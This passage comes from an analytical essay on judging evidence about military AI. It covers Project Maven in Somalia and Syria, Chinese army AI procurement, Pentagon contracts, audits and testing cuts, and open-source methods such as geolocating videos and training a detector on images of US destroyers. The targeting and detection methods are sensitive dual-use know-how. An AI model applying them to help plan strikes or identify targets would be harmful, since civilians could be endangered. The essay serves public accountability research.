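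The secrecy continued after Google said it would leave Project Maven. When a reporter requested records about Google's work on the project, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them (The Intercept, 2019). An official argued that any release would help adversaries identify "capabilities and vulnerabilities" in the Pentagon's approach to AI. Green and Long's argument would justify hiding the conditions in which the detectors failed, but at least some of the 5,000 pages were very likely harmless. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, offered another explanation, that a blanket refusal saves an agency the work of reading the documents.

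Google's motives have since changed. In the January 2026 press release, the Pentagon advertised Google's Gemini by name as one of the models it was giving its staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Google later agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and that its leaders stood firm when nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. Readers would therefore need to allow for understatement in a Google denial from 2018 and for exaggeration in a Google boast from 2026.

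### Maven's early use in Somalia and Syria

The military kept some of Maven's early uses quiet for much longer. Government Executive reported in 2017 that Maven was operating in the Middle East, and Conger and Cameron mentioned its use against the Islamic State. But the public learned important details only in 2026, from Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for the monitoring group Airwars, describes what the book revealed and links the software's arrival to increased civilian harm.

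In December 2017 the US military introduced Maven's software at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed American special forces. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan. The number of US strikes that involved Maven's software is still classified.

The book also revealed that US forces used Maven in the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on his compound, but the software detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, known as Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The Pentagon opened a second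 review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

In 2019 the Pentagon had a good military reason for silence, because disclosure might have led the Islamic State to change how its members travelled. That reason had surely weakened by 2026, after years of changes to the software. The Pentagon may have stayed silent to avoid questions about the dead men, or because officials seldom gain anything by declassifying old records, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

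People can also use the same detection to support opposite claims. A supporter of Maven could say that the software detected what human screeners missed, and a critic could say that it helped kill two labourers. Shabibi calls the strike an "AI-powered attack", which overstates the software's role. By his own account, the software found the vehicle and a commander decided to attack it.

No single discount would have corrected all these accounts. Halving every official number would have cut the Patriot's success rate from 96 percent to 48, still nearly twice the share in which the Army later had high confidence. It would also have cut Google's contract from $9 million to $4.5 million, when Google's own sales team had put it at $15 million, and it would not have helped with Baledogle, for which there was no official number.

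## Procurement records, budgets and test reports

Officials gave the public no figure for Maven's early use in Somalia, but armed forces produce records when they buy and test equipment. Officials write these documents to attract bids, spend money or find faults, and seldom to impress the public, so they are usually more reliable than speeches. Each kind of document supports only a narrow claim, though, and people often cite it as proof of a broader one.

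| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposal | A buyer wanted something and described it | Whether anyone could make it, and whether the buyer went ahead |
| Award notice, which names the winner of a contract | A supplier, and often a price | Whether the supplier delivered, and whether the product worked |
| Contract ceiling | The most the buyer may spend under a contract | How much the buyer has spent |
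| Delivery order | A commitment to buy particular goods | Whether they arrived on time and worked |
| Budget line | What officials want to spend or, once legislators approve it, a commitment of money | What the money bought |
| Audit | Whether an agency had goals, records and controls | How well the system works in the field |
| Test report | Performance under stated conditions | Performance under other conditions |

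### What the Chinese army has bought

China's army publishes many of its contract awards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, searched more than 66,000 records that army units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. It calculated that about 1.9 percent of the army's public contracts between April and November of that year involved AI or autonomy. The 343 contracts are only 0.5 percent of the records, presumably because many of the records were not contract awards.

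McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) did similar work in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, using 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 contracts with listed prices were worth $535.5 million in total, an average of about $256,000 each, which might pay for a modest software project.

The two studies measured Chinese spending on military AI differently, so the gap between their figures doesn't show that spending collapsed. The older study estimated that the army probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, including spending that outsiders could not see. The newer study's total of $535.5 million, or about $270 million a year, is the sum of the prices in public notices. Neither figure is a good measure of what the army spends now.

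The trend within the newer data is also uncertain. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. This is an increase of about 20 percent, though McFaul and colleagues give it as 16 percent. They left out the first four months of each year because some contracts from the start of 2023 were missing. They conclude that the army significantly expanded its purchases of AI. It probably did, but the number of notices would also have risen if the army had bought the same amount and published more of its contracts.

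Award notices are better evidence of who supplies the army. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these were founded after 2010. State-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties still took 11 of the top 15 places. The researchers relied mainly on what companies disclosed about their owners, and they expect many of the seemingly private companies to have informal or hidden links to the state.

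### What the Chinese army has asked for

Requests for proposals contain more detail about the technology. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to identify submarines by sound, recognise people in camouflage, or replace faces in video with samples from a library.

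Most budgets were small, and the army often wanted the work finished within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that many requests were for trials or prototypes, and that the army may not have expected much from any one of them. They found no requests for major weapons, but this is weak evidence about the army's priorities. The army published these requests largely to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry, and it would be unlikely to seek a new missile that way.

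The study sometimes claims more than a request can establish. It describes the army as "openly experimenting with AI-enabled targeting" on land, at sea, in the air and in space, but acknowledges that the documents don't show whether the army got workable products and adopted them. The army is almost certainly doing some experimenting, since suppliers won thousands of contracts in the same two years. To learn whether the 80-aircraft system exists, however, a researcher would have to match the request to an award notice and then look for signs of delivery.

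The army doesn't publish every award, and some of the 9,000 "requests" were only early announcements that a unit intended to buy something. It would therefore also be wrong to conclude from the 2,857 awards that the army bought about a third of what it asked for.

### How CSET chose and read the documents

CSET used almost the same method for the awards and the requests. Researchers searched a larger collection of procurement documents for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "target recognition". They then classified each document as related to AI or not, once by the words in its title and once by asking a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. A person decided when the two results disagreed.

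The model also translated each request into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese. This is a sensible way to handle thousands of documents. A translation mistake could still have caused the researchers to miss a relevant request, but it is less likely to have produced a false example in the study.

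The larger weakness is CSET's broad definition of "AI-related", which covers anything that may involve the development or use of AI, including data collection and hardware that could run AI software. Words such as "server", "data" and "experiment" in an award notice's title counted towards its inclusion. The total of 9,000 therefore includes much that most people would not call military AI.

A different search gives a very different total. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a report by a company that sells data on China, drew on more than 850,000 military procurement records since 2020. It searched for the Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence" and flagged 1,617 tenders. Neither total is wrong, but readers can learn very little from a headline that gives one without the search terms.

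Some requests are also ambiguous in Chinese. The term translated as "target detection" can mean finding something to attack or just detecting an object. Probasco and colleagues note this ambiguity in requests about space, and add that an "algorithm" for tracking satellites might use ordinary orbital mechanics and no AI. They included such requests anyway. They also assumed that requests about the sea had a military or security purpose because the army made them, though the same software can forecast fog or map the seabed.

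The study has three other limits. It covers no classified documents, so it probably misses the most sensitive projects. It doesn't count requests by task or technique, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so it gives no figure for the "preponderance" of requests it reports about deepfakes. The researchers also cite none of the individual requests, which are sensitive and no longer online, though they invite readers with questions to contact them. Outsiders can test CSET's 2020 study far more easily because CSET published its raw contract data.

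### Planted and boastful requests

China could try to mislead foreign analysts by publishing a request for something it did not intend to buy. One fake request would cost almost nothing, but thousands would be expensive because companies spend time and money on bids. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that had bid for the contracts in their data, and many would soon have stopped bidding if the projects had repeatedly turned out to be fake. A pattern across many units is therefore much better evidence than one startling request.

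The disappearance of the documents is also weak evidence against a deception campaign, because officials who had planted them would want foreigners to keep reading them. But the army may have removed them as a matter of routine.

Procurement records are more likely to contain exaggeration than planted falsehoods. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has urged the army to speed up "intelligentization", its term for adopting AI and similar technologies, so an officer who wants money for a routine database has a reason to call it intelligent. Datenna's search would be especially likely to pick up such a request because it looked for that kind of word. CSET's method offers some protection because it used a language model, and for many documents also a person, to check what the buyer was asking for.

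Even a procurement request written in promotional language has to be specific enough for a company to price. Analysts can therefore give little weight to the adjectives and more to the quantities, deadlines, named products and acceptance tests.

### Requests for American chips

Procurement requests can also disprove a claim, such as the argument that the Chinese army has no interest in using American chips for military work. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells many of those chips, has said that the army "simply can't rely" on them. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a May 2025 request from an army laboratory for sixteen Nvidia H100s, chips whose export to China the United States restricts, to use in research with Chinese language models. Another unit asked in July 2024 for time on a supercomputer with Nvidia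 chips.

These requests refute the claim that the army has no interest in American chips. They are compatible with Huang's own statement, since a laboratory might do research with a chip that commanders would not trust in a war. They also don't show that the laboratory received the chips. McFaul and Bresnick, who argue for tighter export controls, report hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026, but concede that they can't tell how widely the army uses the hardware.

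More recent requests name particular language models. In August 2025 a unit asked for a system that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another request was for DeepSeek software to help command groups of uncrewed vehicles. The requests are good evidence that army units were following civilian AI closely. Only a test could establish whether a language model can usefully command a group of drones.

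### What Maven's contracts prove

The United States publishes more about its military spending than China does, but readers easily misunderstand the numbers. In 2025, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract with Palantir to more than $1 billion. Officials expected to want more of the software and got permission to buy it, but they don't have to spend the full amount, so the ceiling doesn't measure Palantir's income.

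The $2.3 billion in the budget request for fiscal year 2027 covers both the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, according to CSIS. Stars and Stripes (2025) describes the Joint Fires Network as a prototype that gives the services and allies a shared picture of targets. Attributing all the money to Maven would overstate its cost by an unknown amount. Congress also has to approve the money.

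A directive to spend a stated sum is firmer evidence. *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) reports on an August 2026 memo from Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary. The $244 million is much less than either of the larger numbers. Palantir also does other work for the Pentagon, so this sum shouldn't count as spending on Maven unless the memo assigns it to Maven.

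In March, Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. That status would make the platform harder for a later official to drop, but it doesn't measure how well the platform performs. The reasons CSIS quotes from Feinberg's memo are strategic, namely the need to invest in AI and make it central to command. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had directed, and the order alone doesn't prove that officials completed it. If they did, the new status may eventually lead to better evidence, because formal programmes usually have written requirements that testers and auditors can check.

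Continued buying is some evidence that Maven is useful. The Pentagon can see error rates and user complaints that outsiders can't, and it has kept expanding the contract. But replacing a platform that more than 100,000 people use would be slow and expensive, so officials might renew it even if it were mediocre.

*Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland, a new customer, had signed a contract for the Maven Smart System. Poland was free to choose something else, so its decision is modest evidence in Maven's favour. But it may also have wanted to work more easily with American forces or to please Washington, and a contract signed in November can't yet show how well the software serves Polish troops.

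Delivery orders are the easiest of these documents to check later. Lawrence reports that the Army ordered eight TITAN trucks from Palantir and Anduril, a company that makes drones and military software, for delivery by March 2028. Anyone can check then whether all eight have arrived. A contract ceiling can't be checked this way because it doesn't commit the buyer to spending any particular amount.

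### An audit of joint command and control

The Pentagon presents Maven as a central part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a much larger plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services and with allies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the congressional auditor that examined the Patriot's record under its former name. Its *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that six years after the plan began, the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending on it or track progress.

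The auditors found that the services were pursuing projects largely in isolation and knew little of what the others had learned from experiments. Overly strict classification kept them from sharing data. The officials GAO interviewed didn't know of anyone working on that problem, and leaders of the joint effort told GAO that it was beyond their authority.

GAO did not test Maven, so its findings don't contradict reports that the platform speeds up targeting. They do undermine any claim about how far the Pentagon has progressed towards joint command and control, because it had not defined how far it had to go. Three months later, the DoD Inspector General (2025), the department's internal watchdog, found a similar gap in an Air Force project to connect American commands with allies' networks. The project had no clearly defined standards for full capability or even for a minimum releasable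 version, so if officials had declared either one complete, no outsider could have shown that they were wrong.

The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and part of the third, but GAO still lists all three as open. In September 2026 Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the conference Harper covered that the department was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at understanding its data architecture as a whole. He had a reason to describe a problem, since he was explaining where his office would work next, but his admission fits what the auditors had found.

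### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The best public evidence about American weapons has often come from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, to oversee trials under realistic conditions and report the results. It answers to the defence secretary and Congress rather than to the officials who run weapons programmes, so it has less reason than they do to hide failures.

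Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Unnamed sources told Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, that the cuts were at least partly a response to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile-defence system. Both explanations could be true, but there isn't enough public evidence to confirm either.

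The size of the cut depends on who is counting and when.

| Account | Whom it counts | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military Times (2025) | All staff | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), June 2025 | Civilian posts, by team | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| The same GAO report, January 2026 | Civilian posts, by team | 89 | 45 | 49% |
| Office of Senator Warren (2026) | Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |

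The last row comes from a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, sent Hegseth in August 2026. They cite GAO for the 126 posts, but GAO's table of posts by team adds up to 89, so the two figures probably measure different things. They also don't mention that the number of posts had recovered to 45 by January. As critics of the cuts, they had an incentive to choose the largest figure, but the cut was severe by any of these counts.

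The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, a decision GAO attributed to several factors. GAO concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing, even with fewer programmes to cover. Warren and Norcross quote GAO's finding that some staff had to take on programmes in areas they didn't know well. For about two months, staff also lost access to a central store of test data that an outside institute had managed.

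Fast-moving programmes may receive the least scrutiny. The letter cites GAO's count of roughly 110 programmes using a faster legal route for prototyping and fielding. The office was overseeing only 15 of them in February 2026. GAO also reported concerns that the services might use this route to avoid operational tests. Many AI projects depend on rapid development, so the Pentagon may buy a new AI system that the office hasn't examined.

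By 31 July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, and Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that all its public reports were gone. Warren and Norcross argue that the law still requires an unclassified version and have asked Hegseth to restore the reports. The removal made the official record harder to find and cite, though it didn't erase copies people had already saved.

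Before the cuts, when the office was fully staffed and published its findings, a lack of reported problems was mild evidence that a system worked. By late 2026 it was much weaker evidence, because the office had fewer people to look for problems and readers could no longer count on seeing what they found.

### Anduril's failed trials and the Army's network

With fewer official reports, the public depends more on leaked ones. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported several failures of Anduril's products. More than a dozen drone boats using its software failed in a Navy exercise off California that May. An engine problem damaged Anduril's uncrewed jet before a test, and a trial of its drone interceptor started a fire in Oregon. Ukrainian soldiers stopped using one of its loitering munitions in 2024 after it crashed and missed targets.

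Anduril replied that failures are normal in weapons development and that these didn't reveal fundamental flaws. This is a fair answer for the trials, because engineers run tests to find faults, and a company that never reported a failure might be testing too gently. Outsiders also don't know how many trials went well, so they can't calculate a failure rate. The reply is less convincing for Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the weapon in combat.

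A month earlier, the press had obtained an internal Army memo about Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield network that Anduril was building with Palantir and other companies. In the memo, written in September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer rated an early version "very high risk". The Army could not control which data each user saw, follow what users were doing, or confirm that the software was secure.

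The Army said the memo was part of its normal process for finding and fixing security flaws. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. In these replies, none of the three denied that the prototype had the problems in September. Palantir's statement could be accurate even if the network as a whole was insecure, because the memo's main complaints were about how the Army controlled access to the combined system.

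The memo is strong evidence about that early version because its author's job was to judge the risk, he was writing for colleagues, and his findings embarrassed his own service. The memo is much weaker evidence about the network in late 2026, since developers can add access controls and activity logs within weeks. A later assessment by the same office, listing any flaws that remained, would be the best way to check the claim that the companies and the Army had fixed them.

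## What images, wreckage and strike records can show

Contracts, test reports and leaked memos come from the organisations that buy and build military AI. Outsiders can also collect evidence from phone videos, satellite images and the remains of weapons. With enough of this evidence, investigators can often establish what kind of weapon was used, what it hit and when, but they can seldom tell whether software suggested the target.

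### Locating a video

Suppose a villager posts a phone video of smoke rising behind a minaret and a water tower. To geolocate the video, or work out where she filmed it, investigators might take these steps:

1. They search for earlier copies, because people often repost old footage as new. Social media sites usually strip out the location that a phone stores with a video, so the caption is only a lead.
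2. They list features that rarely move, such as the minaret, the tower, a bend in the road and the line of hills behind.
3. They search maps and satellite images for a place where those features stand in the same arrangement. Many towns have a minaret and a water tower, but few have them at the same spacing in front of the same hills.
4. They find the camera. If the minaret stands exactly in front of the tower in the video, the villager was somewhere on the straight line through both. A second pair of landmarks gives a second line, and she was standing where the two cross.
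5. They find the explosion. Her video gives its direction from the camera, and a video from somewhere else gives another direction. Sound helps too. It travels about 340 metres a second, so a gap of three seconds between flash and bang puts the explosion about a kilometre away.
6. They estimate the time. Shadows point away from the sun, so if investigators know the date, the direction of a shadow gives the approximate hour.

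Airwars' *Casualty Recording* describes how the monitoring group does similar work for thousands of incidents. Its researchers check local news and social media every day, save copies of what they find and write a report on each incident. They locate each incident as precisely as they can, sometimes to an exact spot with visual proof and sometimes only to a neighbourhood or district. Precision matters when accounts conflict, because one district may contain both the barracks an army says it hit and the market residents say it hit.

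### Comparing satellite images

Once investigators have a location, they look for satellite images from before and after the strike. They line the images up using features that haven't changed, such as road junctions, and check for new craters, burn marks and missing roofs. If a building is intact on 3 March and in ruins on 9 March, something destroyed it between those dates. A video or a resident's message may narrow the time to an hour.

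Images from different days can also differ for reasons other than damage. A low sun lengthens shadows, and tall buildings appear to lean in images taken at an angle. Cloud may hide the site for a week, and two strikes in that time can look like one. Detail is also limited. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a car is about 15 pixels long, so investigators can see that it burned but not the marks that fragments left in its doors.

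### Identifying a weapon from its fragments

Investigators start with photographs that show each fragment where it landed, with something beside it for scale. They compare its shape with pictures of known weapons, especially the fins, engines and guidance parts, which often survive. American parts may carry a five-character manufacturer code, a part number and a date. Investigators then check whether the weapon could have caused the damage. A Hellfire missile's warhead, for instance, weighs only about nine kilograms, which is too small to flatten an apartment block.

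A code on a fragment identifies who made the part, but it may not show who fired the weapon, because several armies may use the same missile. People also move fragments to clear a road or to mislead. Identification of the attacker is much stronger if the fragment appears in a video whose location investigators have already established, and if only one side in the war flies an aircraft that can carry the weapon.

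### Why the software leaves no trace

The US has struck small boats that its government accuses of smuggling drugs. According to theiceman's newsletter article *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, reporters and analysts used footage of the strikes to identify the sensors that filmed them, the missiles and drones used, and the bases the drones flew from. They could not determine whether Maven had found the boats. The missile, the drone and the burning hull would look the same whether an analyst or a program noticed the boat first. Ruins, such as those of the primary school that a strike wrecked in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, can't show how a building got onto a target list either. Even a processor in a drone's wreckage shows only what software the drone could have run.

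The military's own records may not show whether AI was used in a particular strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped identify targets. Airwars found that one strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military acknowledged killing him unintentionally.

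When Airwars asked whether AI was to blame, a military spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If that is true, the investigation's finding is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that none examined the technology used to choose the target. An assessment that doesn't mention AI is therefore almost no evidence that AI wasn't involved.

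Al-Rawi's death may also not have resulted from a wrong detection. Maven may have had nothing to do with the car. If it did flag the car, it may have labelled it correctly, and the people who approved the strike may not have seen that someone was standing nearby.

Physical evidence is still useful for testing claims about results. If an army says its software picks out only military vehicles, a geolocated video of a missile hitting a bus counts against the claim, unless the army can show that the software had no part in that strike. Outsiders need other methods to learn how well the software itself performs.

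### Training a detector on images of destroyers

One such method is replication, in which researchers build a similar system and test it. In August 2023 the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California found a Chinese set of 608 images on Roboflow, a website for sharing computer vision training data. The set was called *Zhousidun*, or "Zeus's Shield", a Chinese name for Aegis, the combat system American destroyers use for air and missile defence. Most of the images showed American destroyers, and someone had drawn boxes around their radars and missile launchers, whereas academic researchers generally put one box around a whole ship.

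In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) trained YOLOv8, a publicly available object detector, on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. They chose YOLOv8 because companies use it widely and it can run on a small drone. They argue that militaries are unlikely to have better detectors than the public does, so their software differs mainly in its training data. If they are right, anyone who obtains a military's training images can estimate what it could build with them.

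They scored the detector by mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision and recall. Computing it takes three steps:

- The tester decides which boxes are correct. Here a box had to share with the true box at least half of the total area that the two covered together. A box of exactly the right size could be off to one side by up to a third of its width.
- The tester ranks the detector's boxes from most to least confident, and works out the precision each time the list reaches another real target. Suppose there are four radars, and the detector's boxes are right, right, wrong and right, so that it never finds the fourth radar. The precision at the three it finds is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the missing radar counts as 0. In the simplest version of the measure, the average precision is 2.75 ÷ 4, or about 0.69.
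- The tester repeats this for each kind of object and takes the mean.

The detector scored 0.926 on the dataset's own test images. Gupta and colleagues say many people who do targeting would consider that quite good. The researchers then built a computer-generated scene of a destroyer on a moderately rough sea and tested the detector on views from many angles.

| Test images | mAP | Recall | Precision |
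|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own 51 images | 0.926 | Not given | Not given |
| All synthetic views | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic views from the side and above | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic views from nearly overhead, like a satellite's | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

If the synthetic images contained 100 radars and launchers, the detector would draw about 30 boxes, of which 26 would be correct, and it would miss the other 74 targets. Recall and precision are measured at one minimum confidence score, while mAP is calculated from the whole ranked list of detections, so a mAP of 0.45 is compatible with a recall of 0.26.

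The score of 0.926 overstates the detector's ability because the test images came from the same sources as the training images, mainly news sites, military websites and Google Earth. It is also the best score from the whole training run, and picking the best tends to inflate the result through luck, although the scores had levelled off by then. But the 0.45 may understate the detector's ability, because a detector trained on photographs may do badly on computer graphics for reasons that would not matter at sea.

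The precision of 0.87 is probably an overestimate, because the synthetic scene had one destroyer on an empty ocean, with no fishing boats, harbour cranes or decoys that the detector could mistake for a radar.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the detector would have limited use for targeting and that no military would be likely to field it, but its usefulness depends on the task. A weapon meant to hit a particular radar has to find that radar, while a drone that only has to notice a destroyer needs to find just one part of it. If three parts are visible and the detector has a 26 percent chance of finding each, it will find at least one about 60 percent of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, since whatever hides one part often hides the others, but the drone would also have many frames in which to find one.

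### Who made the dataset

The researchers could not say who made the dataset or why. The only clue was the name of the account that posted it, "shanghaitech-faxfj", which suggests ShanghaiTech University. They thought its maker could have been a university researcher trying out new tools, a navy computer scientist on a military project, or an undergraduate who hoped to impress defence employers. Any of the three could have collected the same pictures from the web and drawn the same boxes.

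The boxes don't reveal the purpose either. Someone might label radars to help a weapon strike them, or because a distinctive part makes it easier to tell a destroyer from other ships. The idea that the dataset leaked is also a guess. Gupta and colleagues suggest that someone published it by accident, because its content was so military and the account looked academic, but a student looking for a job could have published it on purpose.

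The researchers go too far when they add that Chinese naval planners are "likely" using such techniques to characterise American ships. This may well be true, and the Chinese army's procurement requests also suggest it, but a dataset whose maker is unknown adds little support. The experiment shows that anyone with a few hundred web pictures and free software can build a crude detector of Aegis radars. The researchers built theirs with ten Nvidia P100s, chips that date from 2016.

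A navy would probably do better, since it could add its own photographs. Gupta and colleagues expect that a few real drone images would turn their weak model into a powerful one, though they did not test this. Their scores are therefore closer to the minimum China could do in 2024 than to the maximum, and they don't show what it has done.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Another way to study software from outside is to compare results before and after it arrives. Shabibi did this for US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, using Airwars' records of strikes that local sources or officials attributed to US forces. Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives the counts below. The last row is calculated from the first two.

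| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike.

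The higher toll per strike is uncertain because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk to civilians had not changed, a gap that large would still appear by chance roughly one time in four. The rise from 64 to 153 strikes is far too large to be due to chance.

The records behind these counts vary in quality. Airwars gives a range when sources disagree, and the study uses the minimum. Airwars (2018) lists two to four civilians killed in a strike near El Burr on 1 April 2018, and US Africa Command admitted to civilian deaths there after a year of denials. Airwars has only one source for an alleged drone strike that October and grades responsibility for it as contested. According to a critical analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars sometimes inferred an American role from general references to "international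 partners". Such errors would distort the comparison only if they were more common in one period than in the other, which could happen if reporters paid more attention as the bombing increased.

The military's lower figures are not a safe alternative. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had already documented the bombing campaign strike by strike.

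### The looser rules of 2017

Several other things changed around the time Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, though the White House would not confirm it. Before the change, US forces could generally target suspected members of the militant group al-Shabaab only if they threatened the United States. Afterwards, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, they could target anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. Shabibi also notes that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more.

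These changes alone could explain both the rise in strikes and the higher toll per strike. They took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines roughly 15 months of strict rules with nine months of looser ones. A month-by-month count would be more informative, because strikes and deaths should have jumped in spring 2017 if the rules were the main cause, or later if Maven was. Researchers could make this count from Airwars' records, which are published incident by incident.

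It isn't clear when Maven began to influence strikes in Somalia. Kraus reports that special operators there disconnected the software at first and found it useful only over time, with a contractor's help. So for an unknown part of the "after" period, Maven was in the country but did not influence strikes.

The result also depends on the baseline. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports older Airwars totals by president. Under Bush and Obama, 67 US actions killed at least 59 civilians, or 0.88 per action. During Trump's first term, 276 actions killed at least 134, or 0.49 per action, so the toll per action fell. The Bush and Obama rate may be too high, because small strikes that harmed nobody were less likely to be recorded, and Trump's first term includes most of a year before Maven. But if a longer baseline can reverse the trend, the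 trend is weak evidence about the software.

### What the Somalia study supports

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (The Intercept's version), writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support this. Recorded deaths there tripled, and no one has published data that would explain the increase if Maven was protecting civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians", but its published reply included no figures.

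Shabibi doesn't go so far as to conclude that AI raised the death toll, though the headline suggests it. According to Bot Mutiny, the article acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

The study also can't show that Maven failed to protect anyone. If the looser rules alone would have led to 100 deaths, Maven prevented 21. If they would have led to 60, Maven added 19. Airwars would have recorded 79 deaths in both cases.

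By finding more targets, Maven could also have led to more strikes, and so to more deaths, even if it made each strike safer. Shabibi points out that the rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's aim of finding targets faster. It is just as consistent with rules that allowed more people to be targeted.

Some of Maven's supporters have made causal claims on even less evidence. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of Maven's team wrote that the civilians would have lived if the project had not been delayed. Kraus notes that Maven had no part in that strike. The software might have spotted the civilians, but nobody has shown that it would have, or that the people in charge would then have called off the attack.

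A list of the strikes that used Maven would allow a much better test. Researchers could compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules, but they would still need to check whether crews had chosen to use it for the harder cases. Comparing Somalia with a country that didn't have Maven would be difficult, because the military introduced it in Iraq and Syria the same month and had it at more than 60 sites in 2018.

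Even the simple comparison would be harder to repeat today, because Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and its assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December.

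## Leaks and insider testimony

Leaked documents and insiders' accounts could still reveal some of what armed forces withhold, such as which strikes used Maven. These two kinds of source have different weaknesses.

Reporters who obtain a document first have to establish that it is genuine. They can compare its format with known papers from the same office, check its dates against public events, or ask the organisation that wrote it. The US Army in effect authenticated the leaked memo on its battlefield network by calling it part of a normal process. A genuine document can still be wrong. The spreadsheet behind the Patriot's 70 percent figure was a real Army record, but it was compiled from unreliable telephone calls.

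Reporters who receive an insider's account have to confirm that the person served where he says he did, and then work out what he could see from there. A targeting officer knows how long he spent on each name, but he may not know how officers in the next room used the same software.

### The Gospel

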